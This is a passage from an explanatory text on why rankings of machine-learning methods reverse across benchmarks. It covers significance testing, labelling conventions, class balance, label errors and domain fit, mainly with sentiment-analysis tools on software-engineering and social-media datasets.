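The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 276 pairs, a lead must be about 3.7 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to count as significant. Holm's method gives the same protection but is a little less strict, because it applies the Bonferroni level only to the strongest result. It then relaxes the level step by step for the others, stopping at the first one that fails. Someone who chose a single pair of methods before looking at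 the scores does not need a correction.

Kotawala made 40 comparisons between five language models on four tests, and counted a lead as resolved if it was at least 2.8 standard errors, the size at which a test has an 80% chance of detecting it. Eleven of the 40 leads were unresolved, including all seven of two points or less, and a correction for multiple comparisons raised the number to 14. Even on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine leads between adjacently ranked models in the top ten were unresolved.

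No fixed threshold in points can replace these calculations. For example, a gap of 4.7 points was not significant on *PolyRoute* (2026), a leaderboard for systems that direct text requests.

### Sorting reversals into unresolved and real

Readers can reasonably treat a reversal as real if the confidence interval for the difference between the two methods' scores is entirely above zero on one dataset and entirely below zero on the other. The intervals should allow for variation between training runs and for the number of pairs examined. If either interval includes zero, it is unclear whether the reversal is real.

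In an invented example from Miller, the model Galleon beats the model Dreadnought by 2.5 points on a mathematics test, with a standard error of 0.7. Dreadnought wins by 3.1 points on a programming test and by 2.7 on a multilingual one, with standard errors of 2.1 and 1.7. Dreadnought wins on more tests, but only Galleon's win is statistically significant, so either reversal could be due to chance.

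Testing whether the lead has changed can still be worthwhile. The lead moves by 5.2 points in Dreadnought's favour between the mathematics and multilingual tests. The standard error of this change is sqrt(0.7² + 1.7²), or 1.84 points, so the change is significant. Galleon's advantage is therefore smaller on the multilingual test, although it is unclear whether Dreadnought is better there.

An unresolved reversal doesn't show that the methods are equally good. Showing that requires an interval narrow enough to rule out any difference that would matter, such as two points in either direction. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports a 1.7-point difference between two variants of a method. The difference was not significant, but a test for equivalence also failed. The interval ran from −2.2 to 5.5 points, so the data were compatible with both no difference and a five-point lead.

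## Checking what the labels mean and how the classes are mixed

Once a reader has ruled out chance, the next thing to check is the gold labels. Their meaning and class mix can differ between datasets, and they can also contain errors.

### One website, two labelling conventions

A labelling convention is the set of written or unwritten rules annotators use to decide which label an item gets. Messages between software developers show how much the convention can matter, because researchers have labelled similar ones under different conventions. Novielli, Girardi and Lanubile (2018), in *A Benchmark Study on Sentiment Analysis for Software Engineering Research*, tested four sentiment tools on four sets of such messages.

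Two of the four tools, SentiStrength and SentiStrength-SE, are lexicon methods. SentiStrength is a general-purpose tool that also appears in SentiBench, and SentiStrength-SE is a version of it for software texts that treats words such as "error" and "default" as neutral. The other two, Senti4SD and SentiCR, are supervised classifiers. Novielli and colleagues retrained them on 70% of each dataset and tested all four tools on the remaining 30%.

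Two of the datasets base their labels on an explicit theory of six basic emotions. A text is positive if it expresses love or joy, negative if it expresses anger, sadness or fear, and neutral if it expresses no emotion. Surprise can be positive or negative, so annotators judged it from the context or the researchers left it out. One dataset has 4,423 posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, and the other has 5,869 comments and sentences from Jira, a system for tracking bugs and tasks.

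In the other two datasets, annotators relied on their own impressions. Three researchers labelled comments on proposed code changes by how they would feel if they received them, and later merged the positive and neutral comments into one class. Five researchers labelled 1,500 sentences, also from Stack Overflow, for a project on Java software libraries.

The table gives each tool's macro-F1, with its rank in brackets.

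| Tool | Stack Overflow posts (theory) | Jira comments (theory) | Code reviews (impression) | Java-library sentences (impression) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senti4SD | 0.86 (1) | 0.76 (3) | 0.69 (2) | 0.56 (2) |
| SentiCR | 0.82 (2=) | 0.80 (1) | 0.76 (1) | 0.59 (1) |
| SentiStrength-SE | 0.80 (4) | 0.78 (2) | 0.60 (3) | 0.40 (4) |
| SentiStrength | 0.82 (2=) | 0.62 (4) | 0.57 (4) | 0.41 (3) |

The published table lists 0.84 for SentiStrength on the Stack Overflow posts, but SentiStrength's F1 scores for the three classes average 0.82, which ties it with SentiCR.

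Every tool scores lower on both impression-labelled datasets than on either of the others. Between the two Stack Overflow datasets, scores drop most for the two lexicon methods, by half. SentiStrength-SE goes from 0.80 on the posts to 0.40 on the Java-library sentences, and its weighted kappa falls from 0.74 to 0.12. Kappa measures agreement with the gold labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and this version penalizes confusing positive with negative twice as much as confusing either with neutral.

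The order of the methods also changes. Senti4SD beats SentiCR by five points of accuracy on the Stack Overflow posts but loses to it by two or three on Jira. This reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. The two tools gave different labels to 17% of the Stack Overflow test posts and 12% of the Jira test texts, so the standard errors of the two leads are at most about 1.1 and 0.8 points. However, the one-point gap between the two lexicon methods on 449 Java-library sentences is far too small to interpret.

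### Bad news without bad feeling

Novielli and colleagues read the 272 test texts that all three software-specific tools had mislabelled. Many of these texts state what linguists call a polar fact, something most people would consider good or bad, without expressing any feeling about it. An example is "I tried the following and it returns nothing". Under the emotion theory such reports are neutral, but annotators who went by their impression labelled them negative.

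Polar facts account for 61% of the shared errors in the code reviews and 89% in the Java-library sentences, but only 7% in the Stack Overflow posts and 12% in Jira. In Jira, some of these errors run in the opposite direction. For example, the gold label for "The patch looks good" is neutral, but the tools labelled it positive.

The percentages refer to only about 20 code-review comments and 45 Java-library sentences. They probably understate the effect, though, because they leave out every text that at least one of the three tools got right. A supervised classifier can learn from its training examples that bug reports count as negative, while a fixed word list cannot. This fits the results on the Java-library sentences, where SentiCR found 52% of the negative ones and SentiStrength-SE found 13%.

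Besides their labelling conventions, the datasets differ in their unit of text, which ranges from a single sentence to a whole post, and in their class mix. The classes are fairly balanced in the Stack Overflow posts, 38% of which are neutral, but 79% of the Java-library sentences are neutral. Class mix cannot be the main reason for SentiStrength-SE's drop, however, because the tool's recall fell from 0.79 to 0.13 for negative texts and from 0.83 to 0.15 for positive ones. Recall is calculated within one class, so adding neutral texts does not change it.

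Sampling is harder to rule out. The Stack Overflow dataset consists of posts chosen because they contained words from SentiStrength's own list, so SentiStrength nearly always had something to score. Novielli and colleagues think this explains its good result there, and SentiStrength-SE must have benefited too, since its list is an edited copy. The Java-library sentences, by contrast, were selected at random. To separate the effect of the labeling convention from that of the sampling, someone would have to label the same sentences under both conventions.

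Herrmann, Obaidi and colleagues (2022) did something close to this in *On the Subjectivity of Emotions in Software Projects*. They asked 94 people with programming experience, most of them students, to label 96 statements without any instructions. Half came from the Java-library dataset and half from a set of GitHub comments with labels based on the emotion theory. The participants' median label matched the published one for 27 of the 48 Java-library statements and 33 of the 48 GitHub comments, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

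All 21 mismatches for the Java-library statements involved the neutral class. In 19 of them, the participants chose neutral where the dataset's makers had chosen positive or negative. Both groups had labelled by impression, so people who label this way don't all follow the same convention. For the GitHub comments, seven of the 15 mismatches were between positive and negative. For example, "oh nice find, that's been bugging the crap out of me" is labelled negative in the dataset, but the participants took it as praise. Herrmann and colleagues suspect that the annotators had reacted to single words. Labelling by a written theory evidently doesn't guarantee that other readers will agree with the labels.

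Novielli and colleagues recommend labelling from a theory of emotion, which makes sense for a study of how developers feel. But the Java-library dataset was built for recommending libraries based on what developers write about them, and a report that some code returns nothing is useful negative evidence for that purpose. A tool that does well under one labelling convention and badly under the other may therefore suit only one of these uses.

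The same problem occurs outside sentiment analysis. In Kendiukhov's comparison of methods for inferring gene networks, replacing the reference network caused more reversals than any other change to the test, and one replacement reversed 42.9% of the pairs. The reference networks contain different kinds of evidence. One collects gene links from published papers, for example, and another combines many databases. A method may be good at recovering one kind of link and poor at another. Kendiukhov tested this only on data from immune tissue, so the rate could differ elsewhere.

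### How the share of neutral texts changes the order

Even under a single convention, the mix of classes can decide which method wins. Accuracy is an average of a method's recalls, weighted by how common each class is:

accuracy = share of positive × recall on positive + share of neutral × recall on neutral + share of negative × recall on negative.

The third set of random tweets in SentiBench is 67.4% neutral, 19.6% positive and 13.0% negative. Ribeiro and colleagues printed these results for it:

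| Tool | Recall, positive | Recall, neutral | Recall, negative | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umigon | 70.2 | 76.3 | 68.4 | 74.1 | 67.5 |
| SentiStrength | 42.0 | 92.3 | 25.8 | 73.8 | 57.1 |
| VADER | 81.6 | 52.9 | 65.6 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

Umigon beats VADER by 14 points of accuracy, and the whole lead comes from the neutral tweets. On the positive and negative tweets together, VADER gets 75.2% right and Umigon 69.5%. If p is the share of neutral texts, and the recalls and the balance of positive to negative stay the same, then

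Umigon's lead = 23.5p − 5.7(1 − p).

The lead is 8.9 points when half of the texts are neutral and zero when about 20% are. Below that share, VADER scores higher. Neither tool gets better or worse at recognizing any class, so the reversal comes from the class mix alone.

The formula can also show how much of an observed reversal the class mix explains. Only 4.7% of the sentences in the New York Times set are neutral, and with so few the formula predicts that VADER will lead by about 4 points. Unlike the tweets, the editorials also contain more negative than positive sentences, which lowers the predicted lead to about 2 points. The actual lead is 24 points, 48.0 to 24.1, so most of it comes from something other than the class mix.

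Umigon's recall on positive texts falls from 70% on the tweets to 16% on the editorials, and VADER's falls from 82% to 52%, so the calculation's assumption that both would stay the same does not hold. Positive editorial sentences don't resemble positive tweets, and Umigon's word list seems to suit the editorial sentences especially badly.

### When accuracy and macro-F1 disagree

On these tweets, a tool can reach a high accuracy by labelling nearly everything neutral, as PANAS-t does. SentiStrength is less extreme but still labels most texts neutral. It beats VADER by almost 14 points on accuracy, but it misses most of the positive and negative tweets and scores slightly lower than VADER on macro-F1.

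A rare neutral class has the opposite effect. Only 244 of the 5,190 sentences in the New York Times set are neutral, yet the neutral class makes up a third of the macro-F1. SenticNet identified none of these sentences and still had the highest accuracy of all the tools, 61.9. SO-CAL had the highest macro-F1, with an accuracy of 50.8. SenticNet would be the better choice for getting the most correct labels on similar text, and SO-CAL for recognizing all three classes, although its F1 on the neutral class is only 15.

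Macro-F1 gives every class the same weight, but it still depends on the class mix because precision does. When VADER labels a text neutral, it is right 89% of the time on the tweets and 9% of the time on the editorials, even though its recall on neutral texts is higher on the editorials. Its precision is low there because the editorials have few neutral sentences and many more positive and negative ones that it can mislabel as neutral. The plain average of the recalls, often called balanced accuracy, doesn't depend on the class mix and changes only if a method becomes better or worse at recognizing a class.

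### Texts that a method leaves unlabelled

A ranking also depends on how the benchmark treats texts that a method labels neither positive nor negative. SentiBench's two-class task ignores these unlabeled texts, and SentiStrength has the best mean rank there although it labels only 29% of the texts. The three-class task counts unlabeled texts as neutral, and SentiStrength ranks fifteenth.

The BBC comments show how this works. They include 752 positive or negative comments, and the published percentages translate into these counts:

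| | SentiStrength | VADER |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled positive or negative | 247 | 682 |
| Correct | 232 | 428 |
| Wrong | 15 | 254 |
| Correct, as a share of those labelled | 93.9% | 62.8% |
| Correct, as a share of all 752 | 30.9% | 56.9% |

SentiStrength scores higher than VADER if unlabelled comments are ignored, but lower if they count as errors. SentiStrength is much better for collecting a few hundred clear examples of angry comments. It is less suitable for estimating what share of all comments are angry, because it leaves two thirds of the opinionated comments unlabelled, and these may differ from the ones it labels. VADER labels nearly all the opinionated comments but gets more than a third of those labels wrong.

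A fairer test of skill would compare the tools at the same coverage. VADER gives each text a score, so an evaluator could raise the threshold for a positive or negative label until VADER also labelled only 247 comments, then count the errors.

Coverage matters to a ranking when it differs between methods, but low coverage by itself does not cause reversals. In the gene-network study, Kendiukhov changed the matching of gene names, which raised the share of predictions that could count towards the score by an average of 86 percentage points. No pair of methods changed order, presumably because the change affected all the methods in much the same way.

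### Wrong labels

Some labels are wrong under any convention. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for them in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged items whose labels seemed unlikely given a trained model's predictions. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the two largest datasets. The team counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

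On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 2.9% for a set of IMDB film reviews, about 3.9% for Amazon reviews and 5.8% for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The true rates are higher because the algorithm misses some errors. After experts also checked a sample of images the algorithm had not flagged, the team estimated that nearly 20% of ImageNet labels were wrong.

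Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 image classifiers on ImageNet as a whole, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned to reproduce systematic mistakes in the labels.

The overall ranking stayed the same because the mislabelled images, like a small neutral class, were too few to have much effect on accuracy. Those for which the workers agreed on a better label made up only 2.9% of the test set used for this comparison. Northcutt and colleagues raised that share by removing correctly labelled images, and calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if it reached 9%.

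This result has a problem that the paper does not discuss. For ImageNet, the algorithm used ResNet-50's predictions to flag images and suggest corrected labels, so an image entered the comparison only if people preferred ResNet-50's suggestion to the original label. This favours ResNet-50, which came second on these images, and probably similar models such as ResNet-18. The reversal would probably be less extreme for mislabelled images found without a model's help.

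Benchmarks built from items that models fail on are meant to collect hard items, but they also collect more wrong labels, because a model counts as failing when its answer is right and the label is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this using a recent relabelling of ImageNet by human annotators. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% for the 1,892 images where all 66 classifiers disagreed with the original label.

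ImageNet-Hard is a published benchmark of this kind, and 32% of the images it took from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. But when Guo scored models against the classes that annotators found in those images, none of the top ten moved more than two places. Wrong labels can evidently be common without changing a ranking much, provided they lower all the scores by similar amounts.

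They did not do so in word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, scored the same predictions by 11 systems against three versions of the labels for 4,861 words. The versions were the original labels, a manual revision from 2022, and a new version in which three dictionary editors had reviewed suspicious items. These are the results for four of the systems:

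| System | Original labels | 2022 revision | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH (supervised) | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 (language model) | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.5 (language model) | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| ConSeC (supervised) | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 |

SANDWiCH ranks first on the original labels and sixth of the 11 on the newest ones. Its 1.2-point lead over GPT-5.5 on the original labels could be due to chance, but it trails GPT-5.5 by 10.4 points on the newest labels, which is too large a gap to be chance.

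The new version has a weakness similar to that of the ImageNet study. The editors reviewed only items whose labels a panel of GPT-5.5 variants had disputed, so they were more likely to find errors that had hurt GPT-5.5, as Philippov and colleagues acknowledge. However, Claude Fable 5, which came out after the panel had made its selection, gained almost as much as GPT-5.5. The 2022 revision is even better evidence, because it predates all the language models and already puts GPT-5.5 almost six points ahead of SANDWiCH.

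For AI agents, the gold label is often an automatic check of whether the agent completed its task, and the check can be faulty. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark in which 1,244 of 4,320 attempts had passed only because of such a fault. Correcting the fault lowered the four agents' scores by 24.0 to 33.6 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 9.1 points more than Qwen3.7-Plus, which turned a near tie into an 8.8-point lead for Qwen3.7-Plus.

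Corrections also make old and new scores incomparable. According to *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), GPT-4 scored 49% on the original version of a test of office tasks and 57% on the corrected one. A newer model that scored 57% on the corrected version would only match GPT-4, but would seem eight points better if compared with GPT-4's original score.

Some apparent effects of label errors are harder to interpret. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) re-ranks the agents on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of agents that work in a command line, after removing all tasks that an audit flagged as faulty. One agent rose from eleventh place to fourth, and another fell from fourth to tenth. But the agents from fourth to tenth place are now within 1.5 points of one another, so chance could account for much of their order. Removing tasks also changes the mix of tasks,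 which can reverse near ties even if every label is right.

Land (2026) points out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that the makers of new benchmarks often copy labels from old ones, including the errors. Two benchmarks may therefore produce similar rankings because they share the same wrong labels, so their agreement does not prove that the labels are correct.

### Labels on which annotators disagree

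Many items have no clear right answer, so their gold labels depend on whom the dataset's makers asked and how they combined the replies. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied this with MultiPref, a dataset in which people compare two language models' answers and say which is better. Two experts and two crowd workers judged each of its 10,461 comparisons.

Jha looked at the 2,885 comparisons in which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. The experts and the crowd workers preferred opposite answers in 9.2% of these, but both groups' labels ranked the six models in the same order because most of the differences cancelled out over many comparisons.

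The ranking was also stable because it had only six models. Switching from experts to crowd workers typically moved a model's win rate by about two points, and most of the models were further apart than that. The closest pair, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of changing places. Jha estimates that a switch would have a 28% chance of changing at least one model's position with six models, and an 86% chance with ten models spread over the same range of scores. The estimate for ten assumes that the shifts are independent and roughly normal, which is hard to check with six models.

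The rule for combining votes can matter more than the choice of annotators. The two experts disagreed on about half of the comparisons, so their joint label often depended on a rule for settling disagreements. Jha tried four rules on the full dataset. With three of them, the experts' and crowd workers' labels gave the same ranking. The fourth settled every disagreement in favour of the first answer if anyone had chosen it, and otherwise in favour of a tie. With this rule, the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of only 0.47, and four of the six models changed places. Jha made up this rule as a test and attributes its effect to annotators choosing the second answer much more often than the first.

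Majority voting, the usual rule, gives a text with two votes for negative and one for neutral the same label as a text with three votes for negative. Replacing one annotator could change the first label but not the second. *STABLEVAL* (2026) gives a proof sketch that such one-vote margins can make a ranking depend on which annotators took part, if the methods' scores are close enough.

Seven of SentiBench's 18 datasets have three annotators per text, and the tweets on specific topics have only one. When Ribeiro and colleagues relabelled a small sample of the texts, most of their disagreements with the gold labels involved the neutral class. The choice between VADER and Umigon depends heavily on that class, so their ranking is probably more sensitive to who labelled the texts than the ranking of two tools with similar recall on neutral texts.

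### Questions about the annotation guide

A dataset's annotation guide, or the paper that describes the dataset, should answer most of the following questions. When different methods rank first on two datasets, it is best to read both guides side by side.

- Does "negative" mean that the writer expresses a bad feeling, that a reader would have one, or that the text reports something bad? The examples in a guide are often clearer than its definitions. For software texts, a plain bug report is a good example to look for.
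- What counts as neutral? Some annotators use the label for mixed or unclear texts as well as for texts without any sentiment. Polite phrases are another borderline case, and Novielli and colleagues found that annotators labelled some messages with "thanks" positive and others neutral.
- How much of the context could the annotators see? Ribeiro and colleagues had trouble with some of the New York Times texts because their meaning depended on the article they belonged to.
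- How did the makers choose the texts? If they searched for words from a sentiment list, methods that use the same list have an advantage. If they kept only items that models had failed on, many of the labels may be wrong.
- Did they merge or remove any classes, and how common is each class in what remains?
- Who were the annotators, how many labelled each text, and how did the makers settle disagreements? If the individual labels are available, a reader can combine them in another way and see whether the winner changes.
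- Has anyone corrected the labels since? If so, it matters whether a model helped to choose which ones to check.

Many datasets have no guide, or one that leaves these questions open. A reader can then relabel some texts according to the meaning that matters for the intended use. To compare the accuracy of two methods, the reader only needs to relabel the texts on which their outputs differ, because a new gold label changes both scores equally where the outputs agree. For Senti4SD and SentiCR on the Jira test set, the reader would relabel about 210 texts instead of 1,759. The person relabelling the texts should not know which method gave which label.

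## Checking whether the method suits the text

If two datasets have comparable labels but the methods still rank differently on them, some methods may suit one dataset's texts better than the other's. A lexicon method depends on its word list and rules, and a supervised classifier depends on its training examples. These come from particular kinds of text, so either method can fail on other kinds.

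### How a word list fails outside its domain

Many ordinary words have a different meaning in specialised texts. Suppose a programmer writes, "Added support for the default error page." A general word list may count "support" as positive and "default" and "error" as negative, so a method that adds up the words' scores would label the sentence negative. To a programmer, all three are technical terms. SentiStrength-SE, a version of SentiStrength for software engineering texts, gives them neutral values and finds no sentiment in the sentence.

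Before building *SentiStrength-SE*, Islam and Zibran (2018) ran the original SentiStrength on 392 Jira comments and studied its 151 mistakes. They counted 205 causes, since some mistakes had more than one. Technical meanings accounted for 123 of them, and words whose meaning depends on context, such as "like" in "looks like", for another 35. Islam and Zibran then took 716 words from SentiStrength's list that also occur in programmers' messages and asked three people with programming experience to judge them. The raters found 216 neutral. Some of these regain their sentiment after a personal pronoun, so SentiStrength-SE still counts "my fault" as negative.

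General word lists have the same problem in finance. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) applied a widely used list of negative words, developed for psychology and sociology, to 50,115 annual reports of US companies. Words that are usually not negative in finance, such as "tax", "cost", "capital" and "liability", made up 73.8% of the matches. Words like these occur in almost every report and mostly add noise. But the list also includes "crude" and "mine", which can make the reports of oil and mining companies seem negative just because of their industry.

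The general list also lacked words that are negative in finance, including "felony", "litigation" and "restated". Loughran and McDonald compiled their own list of 2,337 words and compared the two lists by how well they matched stock returns in the days after a report came out. With plain word counts, only the new list showed a clear relationship. The two lists gave similar results, however, when the counting rule gave less weight to common words. This rule multiplies a word's weight by log(N/n), where N is the number of reports and n is the number containing the word. The factor is 0.1 for a word found in 90% of reports and 4.6 for one found in 1%, so "tax" and "cost" hardly count.

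A method that lacks the relevant words labels opinionated texts neutral, which lowers its recall on the positive and negative classes. Words whose meanings have changed mainly lower its precision, because they lead to wrong positive and negative labels. Umigon's poor result on the New York Times editorials looks like a case of missing words. It found only 16% of the positive sentences, but 69% of the sentences it labelled positive were positive, compared with 58% on the third set of random tweets. Positive texts are more common in the editorials, which helps precision. Umigon's list has 1,053 entries, while SO-CAL's, which ranked first on the editorials, has 9,928.

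Rules for emphasis can also fail when the text isn't written like an informal message. SentiStrength treats repeated letters as a sign of feeling, as in "goooing". Islam and Zibran found that SentiStrength applied this rule to the number 20001113 and scored the number as positive. It also treated the "x" in the version number "1.4.x" as a kiss.

These failures change the ranking only if they affect some methods more than others. In the 2018 benchmark by Novielli, Girardi and Lanubile, SentiStrength-SE had a macro-F1 of 0.78 on Jira comments, compared with 0.62 for SentiStrength. But some of that lead may be due to tuning, since Islam and Zibran developed SentiStrength-SE on comments from the same collection.

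### Ranks by type of text in SentiBench

Ribeiro and colleagues calculated mean ranks separately for social networks, comments and reviews. The table gives the two-class positions of eight of the 24 tools, with mean ranks in brackets.

| Tool | Social networks (9 datasets) | Comments (6) | Reviews (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentiStrength | 1st (2.22) | 1st (1.17) | 6th (5.00) |
| Sentiment140 | 2nd (3.00) | 3rd (4.17) | 1st (3.33) |
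| Emoticons | 3rd (5.11) | 10th (11.83) | 24th (23.33) |
| LIWC15 | 4th (5.67) | 5th (6.67) | 14th (13.67) |
| SO-CAL | 10th= (8.78) | 7th (7.50) | 3rd= (4.33) |
| VADER | 10th= (8.78) | 8th (9.50) | 9th (9.67) |
| SenticNet | 17th (17.22) | 11th= (13.00) | 2nd (4.00) |
| Stanford DM | 23rd (22.56) | 17th (15.67) | 7th (5.33) |

Emoticons is the easiest method to explain, because it labels 18% of the opinionated texts from social networks but only 0.04% of the reviews, which contain almost no emoticons. Coverage may also help explain some of the other methods. SenticNet's coverage rises from 75% on social networks to 87% on reviews and SO-CAL's from 68% to 83%, while LIWC15's falls from 72% to 63%. The SenticNet and SO-CAL lists may contain more of the words that reviewers use. This evidence is indirect, because higher coverage does not by itself raise a two-class score.

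Coverage cannot explain the rise of Stanford's model, which labels 89% of the social-network texts and 88% of the reviews. Its makers validated it on movie reviews that are also one of SentiBench's three review datasets, so its seventh place on reviews is weak evidence that it would do well on reviews of other products.

On the three-class task, two tools made for tweets rank much lower on comments than on social networks. Umigon falls from first to seventh, and Sentiment140 falls from seventh to 18th. VADER rises from third to first.

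Ribeiro and colleagues also checked whether tools have an advantage on datasets their makers used. They could do this only for VADER and SentiStrength, whose makers had shared both their tools and their data. Excluding those datasets worsened VADER's two-class mean rank from 9.17 to 9.79 (four datasets excluded) and SentiStrength's from 2.33 to 3.00 (six excluded). They did not consider these changes major.

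This comparison understates the advantage, because the first figure in each pair also includes the other datasets. VADER's printed ranks add up to 165 over all 18 datasets and 137 over the 14 from other sources, which leaves 28 for its own four. Its mean rank is therefore 7.0 on its own datasets and 9.79 on the others. Most of the difference comes from its first place on the 4,200 tweets, since it averages 9.0 on its other three datasets. SentiStrength ranks first on all six of its own datasets but on only five of the other 12.

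SentiStrength has no such advantage on the three-class task, where its mean rank is 13.67 on its own datasets and 13.71 on the others. Where a tool does have an advantage, it may come from tuning or from the makers choosing text that suits their tool, and this check cannot separate the two.

### Why classifiers gain more at home and can lose more away

A supervised classifier can learn that a word has a special meaning on one platform, which a fixed word list cannot do. This helps it classify new texts from the same platform. On another platform, the words it learned may be missing or have a different meaning, and its training data may not include the words that matter there.

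A classifier can also learn how common each class is in its training data. In the Jira dataset, 67% of the texts are neutral and 14% negative, so a naive Bayes classifier trained on it starts with odds of 4.8 to 1 in favour of neutral. In a GitHub dataset with 43% neutral and 29% negative texts, the starting odds are only 1.5 to 1. Suppose a comment contains a word three times as frequent in negative texts as in neutral ones. The classifier trained on GitHub labels the comment negative because 3 is greater than 1.5, while the one trained on Jira labels it neutral because 3 is less than 4.8.

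Novielli, Calefato and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Use SE-specific Sentiment Analysis Tools in a Cross-Platform Setting?*, measured the size of these effects. They trained Senti4SD and SentiCR on 70% of the texts from one platform, then tested both on the remaining 30% and on the test texts from two other platforms. They also tested two lexicon methods, SentiStrength-SE and DEVA, which need no training. The labels in all three datasets are based on the same theory of emotion. The table shows macro-F1.

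| Test texts | Training texts | Senti4SD | SentiCR | SentiStrength-SE | DEVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | GitHub | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| GitHub | Stack Overflow | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| GitHub | Jira | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Stack Overflow | Stack Overflow | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Stack Overflow | GitHub | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Stack Overflow | Jira | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
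| Jira | Jira | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Jira | GitHub | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Jira | Stack Overflow | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The paper prints 0.80 for Senti4SD trained on Stack Overflow and tested on GitHub, but its F1 scores for the three classes average 0.73.

On the GitHub texts, Senti4SD leads SentiStrength-SE by 12 points when trained on GitHub and trails it by 14 when trained on Jira. The test texts and their labels are the same in both cases, so only the training data can have caused the reversal. SentiStrength-SE beats both Senti4SD and SentiCR in all six combinations where they were trained on another platform, although SentiCR comes within a point of it on Jira. The lexicon methods were tuned on Jira comments, so Jira is not an entirely new platform for them.

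When tested on a different platform from the one they were trained on, the classifiers mainly failed to recognize positive and negative texts. SentiCR trained on Jira correctly identified 98% of the neutral GitHub comments but only 24% of the negative ones. SentiCR adds artificial examples of the rarer classes during training, which should reduce the effect of Jira's many neutral texts, so unfamiliar words are probably a larger part of the problem.

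Two other results support this. Removing Senti4SD's features for individual words and word pairs raised its macro-F1 by 3 to 10 points in four of the six cross-platform tests, lowered it in one and made no difference in the other. Novielli, Calefato and colleagues also read 320 texts that both classifiers had mislabelled. In about two thirds of them, the classifiers had mishandled a cue, most often because it was too rare in the training data. Some emoticons are an example, since the same one may appear as ":smiley:" on one platform and ":-)" on another. Differences in how annotators treated polite phrases and polar facts explained 14% of the errors.

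Senti4SD's 12-point lead when trained and tested on GitHub comments is probably too high because of how the dataset was built. To find more positive and negative comments, the dataset's makers had an earlier version of Senti4SD label a large collection, then asked people to label a sample without seeing its answers. They kept the comments on which the people and Senti4SD agreed. About 3,200 of the roughly 4,100 positive and negative comments entered the dataset this way, so the earlier version had already labeled most of them correctly. The eight-point lead on Stack Overflow is a better estimate of how much a method can gain from training on the same dataset it is tested on.

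### Combining tools or matching them to a platform

One possible remedy is to combine classifiers trained on different platforms and let them vote. Obaidi, Holm and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitations of Combining Sentiment Analysis Tools in a Cross-Platform Setting*, tested groups of three classifiers on five datasets. When all three were trained on the dataset that the test texts came from, the vote was one or two points more accurate than the best of the three on four of the five datasets. On the app reviews, that gain was one review out of 69.

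On unfamiliar data, a vote among classifiers was more accurate than its best member in only two of 20 tests, by one point each time. Voting works best when the members are about equally good and make different mistakes. In one test on app reviews, three copies of RoBERTa, a neural classifier related to BERT, scored 0.77, 0.65 and 0.50 after training on GitHub, Stack Overflow and Jira. Their vote scored 0.70, because the two weaker copies could outvote the best one. Someone without labelled data would not know which copy was best, so a vote may still be a reasonable precaution against picking the worst.

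Seventeen of the 20 tests give little information. Ten used the same 341 app reviews, so a difference of one percentage point in accuracy is about three reviews. The other seven used sentences about programming interfaces. On these, the classifiers trained on other datasets all had an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.74, which is slightly above the 0.69 they would have had by labelling every sentence neutral.

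Another approach is to choose a tool to suit the style of the texts. In their comparison of software tools, Obaidi and colleagues examined ten datasets from five sources: app reviews, code reviews, GitHub, Jira and Stack Overflow. Three researchers coded samples for 13 features. People express gratitude in 57.8% of the Jira items but 2.6% of the code reviews. Compliments occur in 63.6% of the app reviews and none of the code reviews. A technical focus appears in 70.1% of the Stack Overflow items and none of the app reviews. The team also calculated eight statistics, such as the number of words and emoticons per text.

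They then trained and tested the tools on each dataset and scored them by the average of micro-F1 and macro-F1. The best tool was always a fine-tuned transformer, a neural network trained first on a large amount of general text and then on labelled examples. SetFit led on seven of the ten datasets. DistilBERT led on one GitHub dataset and RoBERTa on one from Stack Overflow, while ALBERT, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and XLNet tied on one from Jira. The winner therefore varied even within GitHub, Jira and Stack Overflow. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since DistilBERT's lead over SetFit was only two points on about 590 test texts.

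Fine-tuning also needs enough examples. On the smallest GitHub dataset, with 585 texts, BERT and ELECTRA both had a micro-F1 of 0.71 and a macro-F1 of 0.28, which is about what a classifier would get by labelling everything neutral. SentiStrength-SE's macro-F1 was 26 points higher than BERT's on that dataset, but 24 points lower on the largest GitHub dataset.

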